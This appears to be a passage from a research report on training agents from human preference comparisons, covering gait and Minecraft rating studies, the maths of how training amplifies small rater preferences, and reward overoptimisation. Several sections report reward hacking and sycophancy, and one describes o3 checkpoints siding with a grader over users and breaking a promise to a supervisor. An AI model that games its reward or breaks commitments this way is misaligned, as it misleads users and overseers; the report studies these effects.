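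A more recent paper on text-based agents, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), compared people's ratings of agents they had used themselves with a rule-based reward of 0 or 1. The ratings for overall quality, efficiency and human-likeness were almost the same whether the agent had earned a 0 or a 1. The paper attributes much of this to the reward, because its strict matching missed what people regarded as success, and it also gave a 1 to some interactions that made the user's experience worse. Users may also be unable to tell when an agent has failed. The result suggests that a weak link between ratings and scores isn't peculiar to moving bodies, although the comparison with humanoids is loose because text-based agents have no gait.

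### What a natural gait costs

Neither FB-CPR's 39% lower return nor the 26% lower speed of the runner in *Eureka* is a fair estimate of how much performance is lost by moving like a person.

FB-CPR was not trained on the particular tasks, while TD3 was trained separately on each one, so much of the difference could come from specialisation. When Tirinzoni and colleagues trained a larger FB-CPR network, with 288 million parameters instead of 25 million, its share of the best return rose from 61% to 72% and its success on the poses from 48% to 66%. Both models learned from human recordings, so at least part of the original gap came from the limits of the smaller model.

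The *Eureka* comparison has a similar problem. The automatic search tried 400 candidate reward functions (five runs of five rounds, with 16 candidates per round), while the version with written feedback tried one candidate per round. Ma and colleagues were looking for a gait people liked and didn't try to find the fastest one that still looked natural.

Chaikovskaya, Minashina and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking the Full-Order Model Optimization Based Imitation in the Humanoid Robot*, came closer to measuring how much performance is lost to human-likeness. They trained three gaits on one simulated robot, 1.62 metres tall with 23 joints. The first gait was trained only with a reward for following reference movements, generated by a program that computes efficient walking motions for that robot's body. The second combined this reward with others for walking at the commanded speed, staying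 upright and saving effort. The third had no imitation reward.

Fifty-one people aged 16 to 70, most of whom had never worked with walking robots, watched a video of each gait. They rated how natural the motion looked and how well the legs and upper body worked together, from one to five. The researchers also measured energy use and pushed the robot 300 times in each of three ways.

| | Imitation only | Mixed rewards | No imitation |
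|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness, median rating | 4.0 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Coordination, median rating | 3.6 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Recovered from a straight push | 25% | 29% | 58% |
| Recovered from a twisting push | 7% | 19% | 22% |
| Recovered from both together | 9% | 30% | 52% |
| Energy cost of walking (lower is better) | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.91 |

Whether the natural gaits were worse depends on which measure is treated as the task score. The most natural-looking gait recovered from the fewest pushes and couldn't reach the top commanded speed of one metre per second. But both gaits trained with imitation used at least a third less energy than the gait trained without it. The raters' preference would therefore suit a designer who cared about battery life, but not one who expected the robot to be jostled.

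The mixed gait does well on most of these measures. It kept most of the first gait's naturalness and used the least energy of all. But it recovered from a straight push about half as often as the gait without imitation, and 30% of the time, against 52%, when the two kinds of push were combined. Chaikovskaya and colleagues are therefore generous in describing the two gaits as close in robustness.

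The three gaits differed in more than the amount of imitation. Two were trained with a heavy penalty for falling, but the imitation-only gait had none, which probably explains some of its fragility. So this experiment shows that a gait can look good and be fragile, but not that looking good made it fragile.

The raters in this study had little chance to take robustness into account. They watched the robot walk, but the researchers tested robustness by pushing it while it was commanded to stand still. The raters also could not see how hard the motors were working. They gave the imitation-only gait high marks for naturalness and coordination, without being able to see that it recovered from only a quarter of straight pushes. If raters had been asked to choose the best robot from the same videos, they could well have chosen the one most likely to fall over.

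In at least one case, the agent with the more natural gait also performed better. On the hurdles task, Hansen and colleagues used average episode length during training as one sign of naturalness. Episodes lasted about 101 steps for Puppeteer and about 71 for TD-MPC2. Because an episode ended early if any part of the body other than the feet hit the floor, longer episodes also mean that the agent stayed up longer. A rater who took a natural gait as a sign of stability would have been right in this case.

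### From judging agents to training them

The raters in these studies judged finished agents, so their answers didn't change how the agents moved. The human-like behaviour came from recordings or reference movements that the researchers had chosen. *Eureka* is a partial exception, because GPT-4 rewrote the reward code in response to one person's written comments. However, no reward model learned from comparisons, and the twenty votes came after training had finished.

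Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model fitted to the 15-to-5 split would give the slower runner a reward higher by $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. The answers about Puppeteer, with each tie counted as half a vote for each side, would give a difference of about 4.2. This much stronger signal would train an agent to look human. A developer who used it as a measure of quality would be rewarding appearance because of the question the raters were asked, even if they had answered it perfectly.

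In training from comparisons, people are usually asked for an overall choice. *Eureka* asked for the same kind of choice, so it is the most relevant evidence here, but it is also the smallest study, with twenty votes on a single pair of videos. The studies with hundreds or thousands of answers are much better evidence that people can recognize a human gait than of which behavior they would choose overall.

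## Task success and human-likeness in game-playing agents

BASALT, a competition in the video game Minecraft, provides far more overall judgements than the twenty votes on the simulated runners. In 2022, its raters watched pairs of videos and said, for each pair, which player did better, what each had achieved and which seemed more human. But the players who did best usually also looked the most human, which makes the answers less conclusive despite their number.

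### Minecraft tasks without a written reward

BASALT (Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks) is a competition set in Minecraft, a game in which players explore a landscape made of blocks and build things in it. The organisers set four tasks: find a cave, make a waterfall and photograph it, pen two animals beside a village house, and build a new house in the style of the village. They supplied no reward function, because such goals are hard to write as a formula. Teams could build their agents by any method, and people watched videos of the agents and decided which did better.

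*BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) contains the judgements from the 2022 competition, which cover 3,049 comparisons by 65 workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site, Mechanical Turk, who had all passed a quiz on Minecraft. In each comparison, a worker watched two players attempt the same task from the same starting point and was asked to judge which player was "more successful at completing the task".

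Workers first answered questions on the form about concrete achievements, such as whether each player had made a waterfall and ended the video looking at it. They then judged which player moved more efficiently, chose the better location, took the better picture and seemed more human-like. Finally, they said which player was better overall and gave a written reason. They spent about five minutes on each comparison, far longer than the contractors in the 2017 project.

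The order of the questions may have influenced the answers. The form presented the specific questions as a way to help workers decide who had done better, and the question about human-likeness came directly before the overall choice. Workers could easily have taken human-likeness as one of the criteria.

The organisers turned the overall choices into a ranking with TrueSkill, a system that estimates each player's skill from wins, losses and draws, and rescaled the scores so that the average was zero. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports overall scores of 2.43 and 2.17 for two expert human players and 0.73 for GoUp, the winning program. A baseline program that imitated recordings of people scored −0.32, and one that pressed buttons at random scored −1.35. Workers called a draw in 28% of the cave comparisons and 44% of those for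 the house and the animal pen.

### What a single preference leaves out

GoUp walked around until its image recognition found a suitable target, such as a mountain top, and then ran a fixed script of actions. On the waterfall task it scored 1.21, well ahead of the next-best program at 0.43 but behind the human players at 1.94 and 2.42.

The separate questions help to explain the gap. GoUp made waterfalls at close to the human rate, but Milani and colleagues found that it struggled on all the other criteria, including the choice of location and the quality of the photograph. The overall choices show only that workers preferred the human players, not whether a developer should improve how GoUp chooses locations, angles its camera or moves. A reward model fitted only to those choices would have to infer what to improve from whatever features the preferred videos had in common.

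GoUp did make the waterfalls, but the task was to build a "beautiful waterfall" and take a "scenic picture" of it, so workers who considered the location and the view were judging part of the task, not only appearance. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026) considered the BASALT criteria "intentionally fuzzy" and used a simpler score, which counted a waterfall as a success if the agent placed the water and ended the episode with the waterfall in view. A trickle off a low ledge would score the same as a cascade down a cliff, so a rater who disagreed with the score could well be right.

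The task description doesn't mention human-likeness, but the workers' written reasons suggest that the way a player moved could still affect their choices. Milani and colleagues printed one randomly chosen reason for each of the four tasks. One worker chose a player who had met all the requirements for the animal pen and complained that the other "did nothing and still behaved like a bot", so success and movement favored the same player. Another worker, comparing two players who had both failed at the waterfall, chose the one who at least seemed to know how to move around. Four reasons out of more than three thousand can't show how common either case was.

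### The best, the fastest and the most human-like

In the first BASALT competition, the organisers judged human-likeness in a separate set of comparisons and gave a prize for it. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) report in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* that the team KAIROS won both this prize and the main one. This is only weak evidence that task success and human-likeness are correlated, because KAIROS owed its overall win to a very high score on the waterfall task and was close to average on the other three. Shah and colleagues also thought that repeating the evaluation might change the order of the top three teams.

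The KAIROS team ran its own, more informative study, reported in *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks* (Goecks, Waytowich et al., 2022). Seven evaluators completed 268 forms. For each form, an evaluator watched two videos of the same task and judged which agent completed it best, which was fastest and which behaved more like a human.

The evaluators compared four types of player. The human players came from recordings supplied by the organisers, and not all of them had succeeded. The hybrid program, which was the team's competition entry, learned to navigate from such recordings and used hand-written routines for steps like building. The engineered program used the same routines but explored at random. The cloning program had no routines and learned everything by imitating the recordings. Goecks and colleagues calculated a separate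 TrueSkill score for each question:

| | Best at the task | Fastest | Most human-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human players | 32.6 | 28.4 | 36.4 |
| Hybrid program | 25.5 | 27.6 | 26.9 |
| Engineered program | 24.2 | 26.9 | 26.0 |
| Cloning program | 20.3 | 19.4 | 20.1 |

The order is the same on all three questions, but the gaps differ in size. The human players led the hybrid program by about seven points on task performance and more than nine on human-likeness, but by less than one on speed. Each score has an uncertainty of one to two points, so the hybrid and engineered programs' scores are too close to show which did better.

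The rankings differ more within individual tasks. On the waterfall task, the human players scored 18.9 for speed, while the hybrid and engineered programs both scored about 29. Goecks and colleagues explain that people took longer to find a good spot and to end the episode. Evaluators still ranked the human players second for task performance and almost level with the hybrid program for human-likeness, so they evidently didn't equate speed with task performance.

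On the cave task, the cloning and engineered programs both scored 24.3 for task performance, but the cloning program scored 21.5 for human-likeness and the engineered one scored 26.6. Evaluators apparently could rate a program less human-like without rating it less successful.

Across the sixteen combinations of task and player type, the published scores for task performance correlate more strongly with those for human-likeness (0.91) than with those for speed (0.80). (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise together in a perfectly straight line.) Without the human players, the order reverses, with correlations of 0.72 for human-likeness and 0.88 for speed. The result depends heavily on the few human players because they scored far higher than the others on both task performance and human-likeness. Twelve or sixteen noisy points can't establish which rating matters more.

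### Passing as human at similar levels of skill

Other researchers have varied the way an agent moves while keeping its skill roughly constant. Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021), in *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, used a commercial action game where a character had to run to a marked place on a large map. They trained two agents with the same reward, which favoured reaching the goal quickly. One received only numbers, such as the goal's direction and distance, while the other also received a coarse image showing how far away things were.

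Sixty people, in two groups of thirty, then watched pairs of videos and chose which video in each pair was more likely to show a human player. Both agents reliably reached the goal, but participants correctly picked the human 84% of the time against the agent with the depth image and 77% of the time against the numbers-only agent.

When judges compared the two agents with each other, one group found the agent with the depth image more human-like in 78% of comparisons on average, and the other group in 62%. Within each group, some judges nearly always favoured one agent and others were divided. The researchers had matched the videos across the groups, but each group had earlier seen different agents alongside human players. Devlin and colleagues suggest that this may have changed what looked human to the judges.

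In *Navigates Like Me*, Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023) built a third agent to pass the test. They started with the agent that used the depth image, added penalties for swinging the camera suddenly, bumping into walls and moving too slowly, and let it turn by smaller angles. By the end of training, all three agents took about the same time to reach the goal.

New judges, recruited online, each watched six pairs of videos in which one player was human. The median judge identified the human in five of six pairs when the other player was either of the older agents, but in only three of six, the same as guessing, when it was the new agent. Only the new agent passed by the researchers' criterion. The new agent was therefore much more human-like than the older ones but took about as long to reach the goal, although a designer might reasonably count hitting fewer walls as an improvement in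 skill.

The judges explained their choices, and the researchers sorted 395 of the explanations by the cues they mentioned. Smooth movement came up most often. Judges also looked for signs that the character knew where it was going and responded to its surroundings, for example by keeping to paths or collecting useful items. Some mentioned collisions.

Judges who usually identified the human tended to regard smooth movement as human, while less accurate judges were more likely to see it as a sign of a machine. Familiarity with video games did not predict accuracy. The question was also ambiguous. The researchers asked who moved more like a person in the real world. But in a sample of 53 explanations, 11 were clearly about how people control game characters and only 2 were clearly about real-world movement. The other 40 could have meant either.

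A preference for human-likeness could therefore push training in different directions, depending on what raters believe about machines. It could even lead raters to mark down skilled behaviour. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, notes that a Turing test measures resemblance to people, and that some intelligent behaviour, such as fast and faultless arithmetic, looks inhuman.

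### Separating human-likeness from skill

The navigation judges didn't say which agent performed the task better, so their answers can't show whether style influences an overall choice. The BASALT workers did make an overall choice, but the human players were rated both the most competent and the most human-like. Because the two ratings were correlated, they can't show which quality led the workers to their choice.

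The Bradley–Terry formula makes the problem easy to see. Let $\Delta T$ be how much better player A did at the task than player B, and $\Delta H$ how much more human-like A looked. If raters give these differences weights $a$ and $b$, the chance that they prefer A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a\,\Delta T + b\,\Delta H)}}$$

Suppose a human player is one unit ahead of a program on both measures and raters prefer the human 88% of the time. This result determines only the sum of the weights, $a + b = 2$. Raters who care only about success ($a = 2$, $b = 0$), only about human-likeness ($a = 0$, $b = 2$) or equally about both ($a = b = 1$) would all produce the same 88%, so more comparisons of the same kind would not distinguish between them.

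The informative pairs are those where one player does better and the other looks more human. If player A is one unit ahead on success and player B is one unit ahead on human-likeness, raters who care only about success will choose A 88% of the time, those who care only about human-likeness 12%, and those who weigh the two equally 50%.

Poor performance can also make a player look less human. In the study by Goecks and colleagues, the cloning program learned entirely from recordings of people, yet it ranked last for human-likeness. The researchers attributed this to its lack of the routine that helped the other programs escape from water and other obstacles. If so, raters who cared only about success would still appear to favour human-like players, because failure made the unsuccessful players look less human.

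Training labels can also conflate human-likeness with task success. NotYourRL, which came third in 2021, automatically labelled any clip of a human player as better than any clip of an agent. Its reward model predicted the preferred clip more than 80% of the time, but training on it brought no visible improvement, and the team left it out of its final entry. Shah and colleagues suggest that the examples were easy to tell apart but carried too little information about the task. A model could get many of these labels right by recognising whether a human was playing, without learning what makes a good waterfall.

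People sometimes judge a less skilled agent to be more human-like. In *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (2026), fifteen people played against three types of computer opponent. Five of them chose an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning as the most human-like, though it won only 1.1% of its games. Only one chose an agent that followed a hand-written decision tree, which won 13.3%. The other nine chose an agent guided by a language model, which also won the most games, at 25.6%. The five-to-one split could easily be chance, but opponents like these two would be useful for testing overall preference.

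The 2022 BASALT data may already contain enough suitable pairs. Milani and colleagues suggest using the specific questions to find out what most influences the overall judgement. One could leave out the human players and look for pairs in which one program made a waterfall and the other seemed more human-like. Pairs in which both programs made waterfalls of similar quality would show whether human-likeness matters when success is equal. However, each worker answered all the questions about a pair, so a good overall impression could have raised the score for human-likeness. Asking different people about success, human-likeness and overall preference would avoid this.

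A further experiment could vary success and style independently. The human-like runs could come from an agent, since the best agent in the study by Guo and colleagues won 71% of its comparisons for human-likeness, against 74% for recordings of people. Researchers could show raters a jerky run and a smooth run by navigation agents that both reach the goal in the same time, and ask which player did better. They could then repeat the comparison with the smooth run stopping a few metres short. Raters who prefer the smooth run only when both players reach the goal would be using style to break a tie. If they still prefer it when it stops short, they have either missed the failure or put style ahead of success. Researchers could find out which by asking them separately whether each player reached the goal.

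## How training enlarges a small preference for appearance

Once a reward model turns raters' preferences into a reward, the training algorithm searches for whatever behaviour scores highest, even if only by a small margin. A mild preference among raters can therefore become a consistent behaviour in the agent.

The robot that lurches to its flag (clip A) and the one that strides past it (clip B) are enough to show how. Suppose that raters see all of this, and that they give success a weight of 1 and a natural look a weight of 1.5. Clip A is then worth 1 to them and clip B is worth 1.5. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the chance that a rater prefers B is

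$$P(B \succ A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(1.5 - 1)}} \approx 0.62$$

With enough comparisons, a reward model recovers the same difference of 0.5 between the two clips.

### From 62% to always

Let $p$ be the share of attempts in which the agent behaves as in clip B. Its average reward is

$$1.5\,p + 1\,(1 - p) = 1 + 0.5\,p$$

The average reward rises linearly with $p$, so the policy with the highest reward has $p = 1$ and always does B. An agent that starts at 50:50 earns 1.25 on average. B earns 0.25 more than that, so the algorithm makes B more likely and A less likely. The average then rises towards 1.5, but B's reward stays above it until the agent no longer does A. By then, the average learned reward has risen by a fifth and the success rate has fallen from 50% to zero. A smaller reward gap between the clips would slow this process but not change the outcome.

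Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, make the same argument about a language model whose raters split 51 to 49 between two responses. A model that purely maximises reward gives the majority's choice every time. Whether that is a fault depends on why the raters split. If every rater slightly prefers B and sometimes answers at random, an agent that always does B suits them all. If 62% of raters firmly want B and 38% firmly want A, the same agent ignores more than a third of them. The comparisons can look identical in the two cases, and in both the robot never reaches the flag, even if the designer wanted it to.

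### A penalty for leaving the starting policy

The penalty that keeps a language model near its starting point usually depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the new policy's probabilities equal the old ones and grows as they separate. With penalty strength $\lambda$ and a 50:50 start, the agent maximises

$$1 + 0.5\,p - \lambda \left[ p \ln \frac{p}{0.5} + (1 - p) \ln \frac{1 - p}{0.5} \right]$$

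Setting the derivative with respect to $p$ to zero gives

$$\ln \frac{p}{1 - p} = \frac{0.5}{\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, the right-hand side is 5, so the odds of B are $e^5$, or about 148 to 1. The penalty barely helps, because the agent still does B 99.3% of the time.

For any two behaviours, the solution is

$$\text{final odds} = \text{starting odds} \times (\text{raters' odds})^{1/\lambda}$$

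The raters favor B by odds of about 1.65 to 1, and a strength of 0.1 raises those odds to the tenth power. At a strength of 0.5, the agent would do B 73% of the time. At a strength of 1, it would do B 62% of the time, matching the raters, a special case that Xiao and colleagues also point out.

The result also depends on the starting odds. An agent that initially does B in 1% of attempts ends up doing it in 60%, but one that starts at 0.01% reaches only 1.5%. A 50:50 start is unusual in practice. When Xiao and colleagues drew pairs of responses from two language models, the starting model often gave nearly all the probability to one response in the pair, possibly because the responses differed in length.

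*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) tested whether a bias in the reward predicts how responses change when they are selected for high reward. The researchers studied agreement with a user's mistake, which can please a rater without making an answer correct. For each factual question, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on 30 to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made agreement more common on the questions where it had the higher average reward and less common on the rest, so selection strengthened the reward's bias in both directions.

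The average reward can mislead when training is hard, as Shapira and colleagues also show. Suppose one awkward success competes with ten natural-looking failures. Raters choose each of nine failures over the success 60% of the time, but choose the tenth, in which the robot walks into a wall, only 1% of the time. The tenth clip pulls the failures' average reward just below the success's, so gentle training makes failure slightly rarer. Hard training drops the tenth clip but favors the other nine over the success, so failure becomes more common.

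### When raters miss some failures

So far the raters have cared more about look than success. Now suppose that they weight success at 3 and look at only 0.5. A rater who notices that clip B fails will compare 3 with 0.5 and choose B about 8% of the time. A rater who misses the failure credits both clips with success, compares 3 with 3.5 and chooses B 62% of the time. If raters notice the failure with probability $d$, B's overall share of the votes is

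$$0.076\,d + 0.622\,(1 - d)$$

This exceeds one half when $d$ is below about 0.22. So B wins if more than roughly 78% of raters miss the failure, even though all of them care six times as much about success as about look. Applying the penalty of strength 0.1 and a 50:50 start gives the agent's behaviour:

| Chance that a rater notices the failure | Raters who choose B | Attempts in which the trained agent does B |
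|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35% | 0.2% |
| 30% | 46% | 16% |
| 20% | 51% | 63% |
| 10% | 57% | 94% |
| 0% | 62% | 99% |

Only 11 votes in a hundred change sides between the second row and the fourth, but the agent goes from mostly succeeding to almost always failing. A modest improvement in what raters can see, like the white lines in the ball-grasping task, could therefore have a large effect. Training also enlarges a majority for success, which is why training on comparisons works as well as it does. In the first row, half the raters miss the failure, but the agent still learns to reach the flag almost every time.

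Without a penalty, the agent would switch from never doing B to always doing it as $d$ fell past 0.22. Xu (2025) analyses such jumps mathematically in *The Policy Cliff*. When two behaviours have nearly equal value, a tiny change in the reward can replace one optimal policy with a very different one. Xu proves that rewarding some randomness in the agent's choices makes the change gradual, but the agent then sometimes chooses the worse behaviour. The penalty has the same effect in the table because it keeps the agent close to its 50:50 start, which keeps its choices random.

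### Learning the easier cue

Raters who see every failure and care only about success can still train an agent that looks good but fails. Suppose they give success a weight of 2.5 and appearance a weight of zero. Early in training, every comparison pairs a natural-looking success with an awkward failure, and the raters choose the success 92% of the time. As with the Minecraft players, their choices determine only the sum of the two weights, so a reward model that gives success a weight of 0.5 and appearance a weight of 2 fits the comparisons perfectly.

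Training then leads the agent to behave as in clips A and B, which no rater has compared. The reward model scores A at 0.5 and B at 2. This gap is three times as large as in the first example, and with a penalty of 0.1 it makes the odds of B over A more than three million to one. Raters would have chosen A 92% of the time. The mistake arose entirely in the reward model, because the raters didn't miss a failure or favour appearance.

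A model might well rely on appearance, since a gait is visible in every frame while success may depend on a small distance in the last frame. Some evidence suggests that limited models rely on simple cues. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model. Smaller models, and models held closer to their starting point, relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

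*Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports two cases of this in training a companion chatbot. In one, the researchers fine-tuned a large reward model on pairs of replies in which the better reply was usually the longer one. The reward model picked the better reply in 98% of test pairs. But when they trained the chatbot on it, replies grew to the maximum length allowed within a few steps, whatever their quality. A manual check confirmed that longer replies were often better in the data, so length was a useful sign of quality until the chatbot learned to write longer replies without making them better.

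The other case concerned human-likeness. The researchers trained a judge to tell whether a person or a machine had written a sentence, without showing it the conversation. It was right 91% of the time on both ordinary examples and deliberately difficult ones. A second judge, which was also given the conversation, scored 89% on the ordinary examples but only 31% on the difficult ones. Although the first judge did better on these tests, training on it produced a chatbot that wrote natural-sounding sentences without regard for logical consistency, and only the second judge proved usable as a reward.

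The second judge was trained on conversations in which the researchers had replaced a person's last reply with a machine's, or swapped the user's last message for one from another conversation. This was meant to make it assess whether a reply fitted what came before, which a judge given only the sentence cannot do, however accurate it is. The result shows that rewarding human-likeness can make replies less coherent, and that high accuracy on a fixed test does little to stop an agent from finding a judge's weaknesses during training. Zhang and colleagues describe the loss of consistency but don't measure it. The result also isn't evidence that raters overvalue human-likeness, because the judge's labels recorded who wrote each sentence, not which sentence people preferred.

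### Overoptimisation

Overoptimisation occurs when training keeps raising a learned reward while real quality stalls or falls. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Researchers had often seen the effect but seldom measured it, because tracking real quality throughout training takes many human judgements.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this cost by replacing the raters with a large "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained smaller reward models on the labels, and optimised language models against these smaller models. As optimisation continued, the gold score rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

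One of their methods was best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. If $K$ is the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

$$R = \alpha \sqrt{K} - \beta K$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the reward model. The first term dominates at the start and the second later on, with a peak at $\sqrt{K} = \alpha / 2\beta$. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula using up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar rise and fall with a slightly different formula.

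Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak gold score, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. A KL penalty worked much like stopping early. It kept the policy closer to its starting point but did not improve the gold score at any given distance.

Random error in the reward model can't easily explain the fall in true reward. Gao and colleagues show that if the learned reward were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, the true reward would still rise with the learned one, only more slowly. Something else must cause a fall, and one candidate is that the policy trades success for appearance. In the easier-cue example, the agent abandons successes as its learned reward rises. But the gold-model experiments didn't identify which features the policies were exploiting.

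More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. With the amount of optimisation chosen to maximise the gold score for each reward model, the gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which increases by only about 40% over that 500-fold range. Their theory also implies that the distance a policy can safely move grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The pattern held when they added random errors that changed a third of the labels. However, they selected and reweighted existing responses rather than training a policy.

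Both studies define real quality as whatever the simulated rater values. They therefore measure how far a reward model departs from its raters, without testing whether the raters judge the task well. By that standard, the first two-clip example involves no overoptimisation, because the raters' own valuation rises with the reward.

### Siding with the grader

All of these routes can operate in an agent that has no information about its raters. But a language model may learn during training that something is scoring its work, and may start to optimize for the score itself. It could then favour appearance on an unfamiliar task simply because it predicts that appearance will score well.

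Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this tendency in four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards one coding style and users who prefer another. For a second copy, the two styles were swapped. If both copies write code in the style their documents say the grader rewards, the model is following the grader's preference over the users'.

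Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions favored the grader more, whether it conflicted with the users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. Results changed much less when the conflict didn't involve the grader, so the later versions weren't simply more responsive to documents of this kind.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task. After reading documents saying that the grader rewards completion and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, the late version broke its promise 87% of the time. When the documents said that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants completion, it broke its promise 9% of the time. The early version's rates were 40% and 24%. The late version's rate was already close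 to 87% before it read any documents, so the larger change came when the documents said that the grader rewards honesty.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning made this model more sensitive to what it expected its grader to reward. But it comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the documents described an automated grader, not people. Højmark and colleagues therefore don't show that training on human comparisons teaches an agent to cater to human tastes, though language models do sometimes produce more misleading text after such training.

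### When the effect stays small

The table above shows that if most raters notice failure and care about it, training enlarges their preference for success rather than appearance. Training that changes the policy only slightly also limits the shift toward appearance, particularly if the starting policy almost never produces failures that look good.

A preference for appearance can be harmless when the agent can look good without giving up success. If the first example also had a clip C, in which the robot walks naturally and reaches the flag, C would earn $1 + 1.5 = 2.5$, one point more than B. An agent that starts with the three behaviours equally likely, and trains with a penalty of 0.1, will do C more than 99.9% of the time. It will therefore nearly always reach the flag, even though the raters still weight appearance above success.

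This depends on whether the agent can find C. If C makes up one in ten thousand of its initial attempts, with the rest split evenly between A and B, the ideal solution still produces C in 81% of attempts. At one in a million, C's share drops to 4%, and B takes most of the rest. Even these figures overstate C's share, because a real algorithm can't reinforce behaviour it has never tried. On hard tasks, an agent is likely to find a good-looking failure before it finds success, as probably happened with the hovering hand.

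New comparisons help when the reward model has learned the wrong cue. Once the agent starts producing clips like B, raters who care only about success will reject them 92% of the time, and a few dozen of these judgements are enough to show that appearance was not what they wanted. The comparisons must use clips from the current agent, because success and appearance could remain correlated in a larger set of old ones. Raters who miss the failure or truly prefer the look will judge the new clips as they judged the old ones, so correcting the reward then requires a better view or a separate reward for the task.

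## Agents trained on human judgements compared with agents trained on the task score

The calculations above show what training does with a given preference, but not what real raters prefer. The most direct way to find out is to train the same learner twice, once with people answering the comparisons and once with a synthetic rater that always chooses the clip with the higher task score. If the algorithm, the length of training and the number of comparisons stay the same, any consistent difference between the two agents should come from the raters.

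Researchers usually grade both agents on the task score, which favours the agent trained on it. The agent trained on human judgements can score lower because its raters missed failures or preferred a certain appearance, but also because they wanted something the score leaves out. If it scores higher, the result is easier to interpret, because it means the differences between the raters' judgements and the score helped the agent learn the task.

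### Simulated robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues made this comparison on eight simulated robotics tasks. For each task, they trained one agent on 700 human comparisons and others on 350, 700 or 1,400 synthetic ones. The human comparisons were usually only slightly less effective than the synthetic ones. Depending on the task, agents learned from human comparisons either as efficiently or about half as efficiently.

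On seven Atari games, contractors answered 5,500 comparisons per game. Most of the resulting agents played about as well as agents trained on the same number of synthetic comparisons, or slightly worse. Often they only matched agents trained on 40% fewer synthetic comparisons. The researchers suggest that contractors may have made mistakes, judged the same game inconsistently with one another, or worked at an uneven pace, which concentrated the comparisons in a few kinds of situation. None of these reasons involves appearance, and the instructions left little room for taste. Contractors played the game for five minutes, then judged clips by a short list of good and bad events, such as shooting an enemy ship or getting shot.

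The clearest failure was Q\*bert, in which the player hops between blocks to change their colour. The agent trained on human feedback never learned to beat the first level, while one trained on synthetic comparisons eventually performed almost as well as one trained on the game's real score. The synthetic rater could read the points earned in each clip directly from the game, but a person had to judge from 1.7 seconds of play whether anything good had happened. The researchers suspected that the short clips confused human raters. If so, the raters missed what mattered rather than preferring the wrong thing.

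On Enduro, a racing game in which the aim is to overtake other cars, an agent trained on human comparisons outscored one trained on the real score with the same algorithm. An agent that starts by acting at random hardly ever passes a car, so the real score gives it almost no reward to learn from. The synthetic rater has a similar problem, because it calls a tie when neither clip earns any points. Human raters, however, also rewarded progress towards passing a car.

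Human comparisons also did significantly better than synthetic ones for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that has to run. Raters were instructed to prefer the upright robot and to compare speed only if both robots were upright or neither was. Posture is close to what this report calls appearance, yet giving it priority raised the task score, presumably because a robot has to get off its back before it can run. The task's own reward included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful. The improvement was partly due to the instructions, since the raters may not have put posture first without them.

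In both cases, the task score was a reasonable measure of the goal but was hard for the agent to learn from. This is a different problem from a score that measures the wrong thing. The designer still wanted a fast robot, and the raters' choices made it easier for the agent to learn to move fast.

Small differences in these results mean little, because each human-trained agent comes from a single run. The synthetic results are averages of five runs for the robots and three for the games. On two of the robot tasks, one of the researchers did the judging instead of contractors.

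Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, extended the method to nine games and first trained agents to imitate an expert's play. Contractors judged the clips in some runs, but a synthetic rater judged them in most. In Private Eye, a game that requires a lot of exploration, training on synthetic comparisons made the agent play much worse than imitation alone did, even though no human error or taste affected those comparisons. The damage disappeared only when the researchers added automatic comparisons that ranked the expert's clips above the agent's early ones. Agents with no expert play to imitate made no progress in Private Eye or Montezuma's Revenge.

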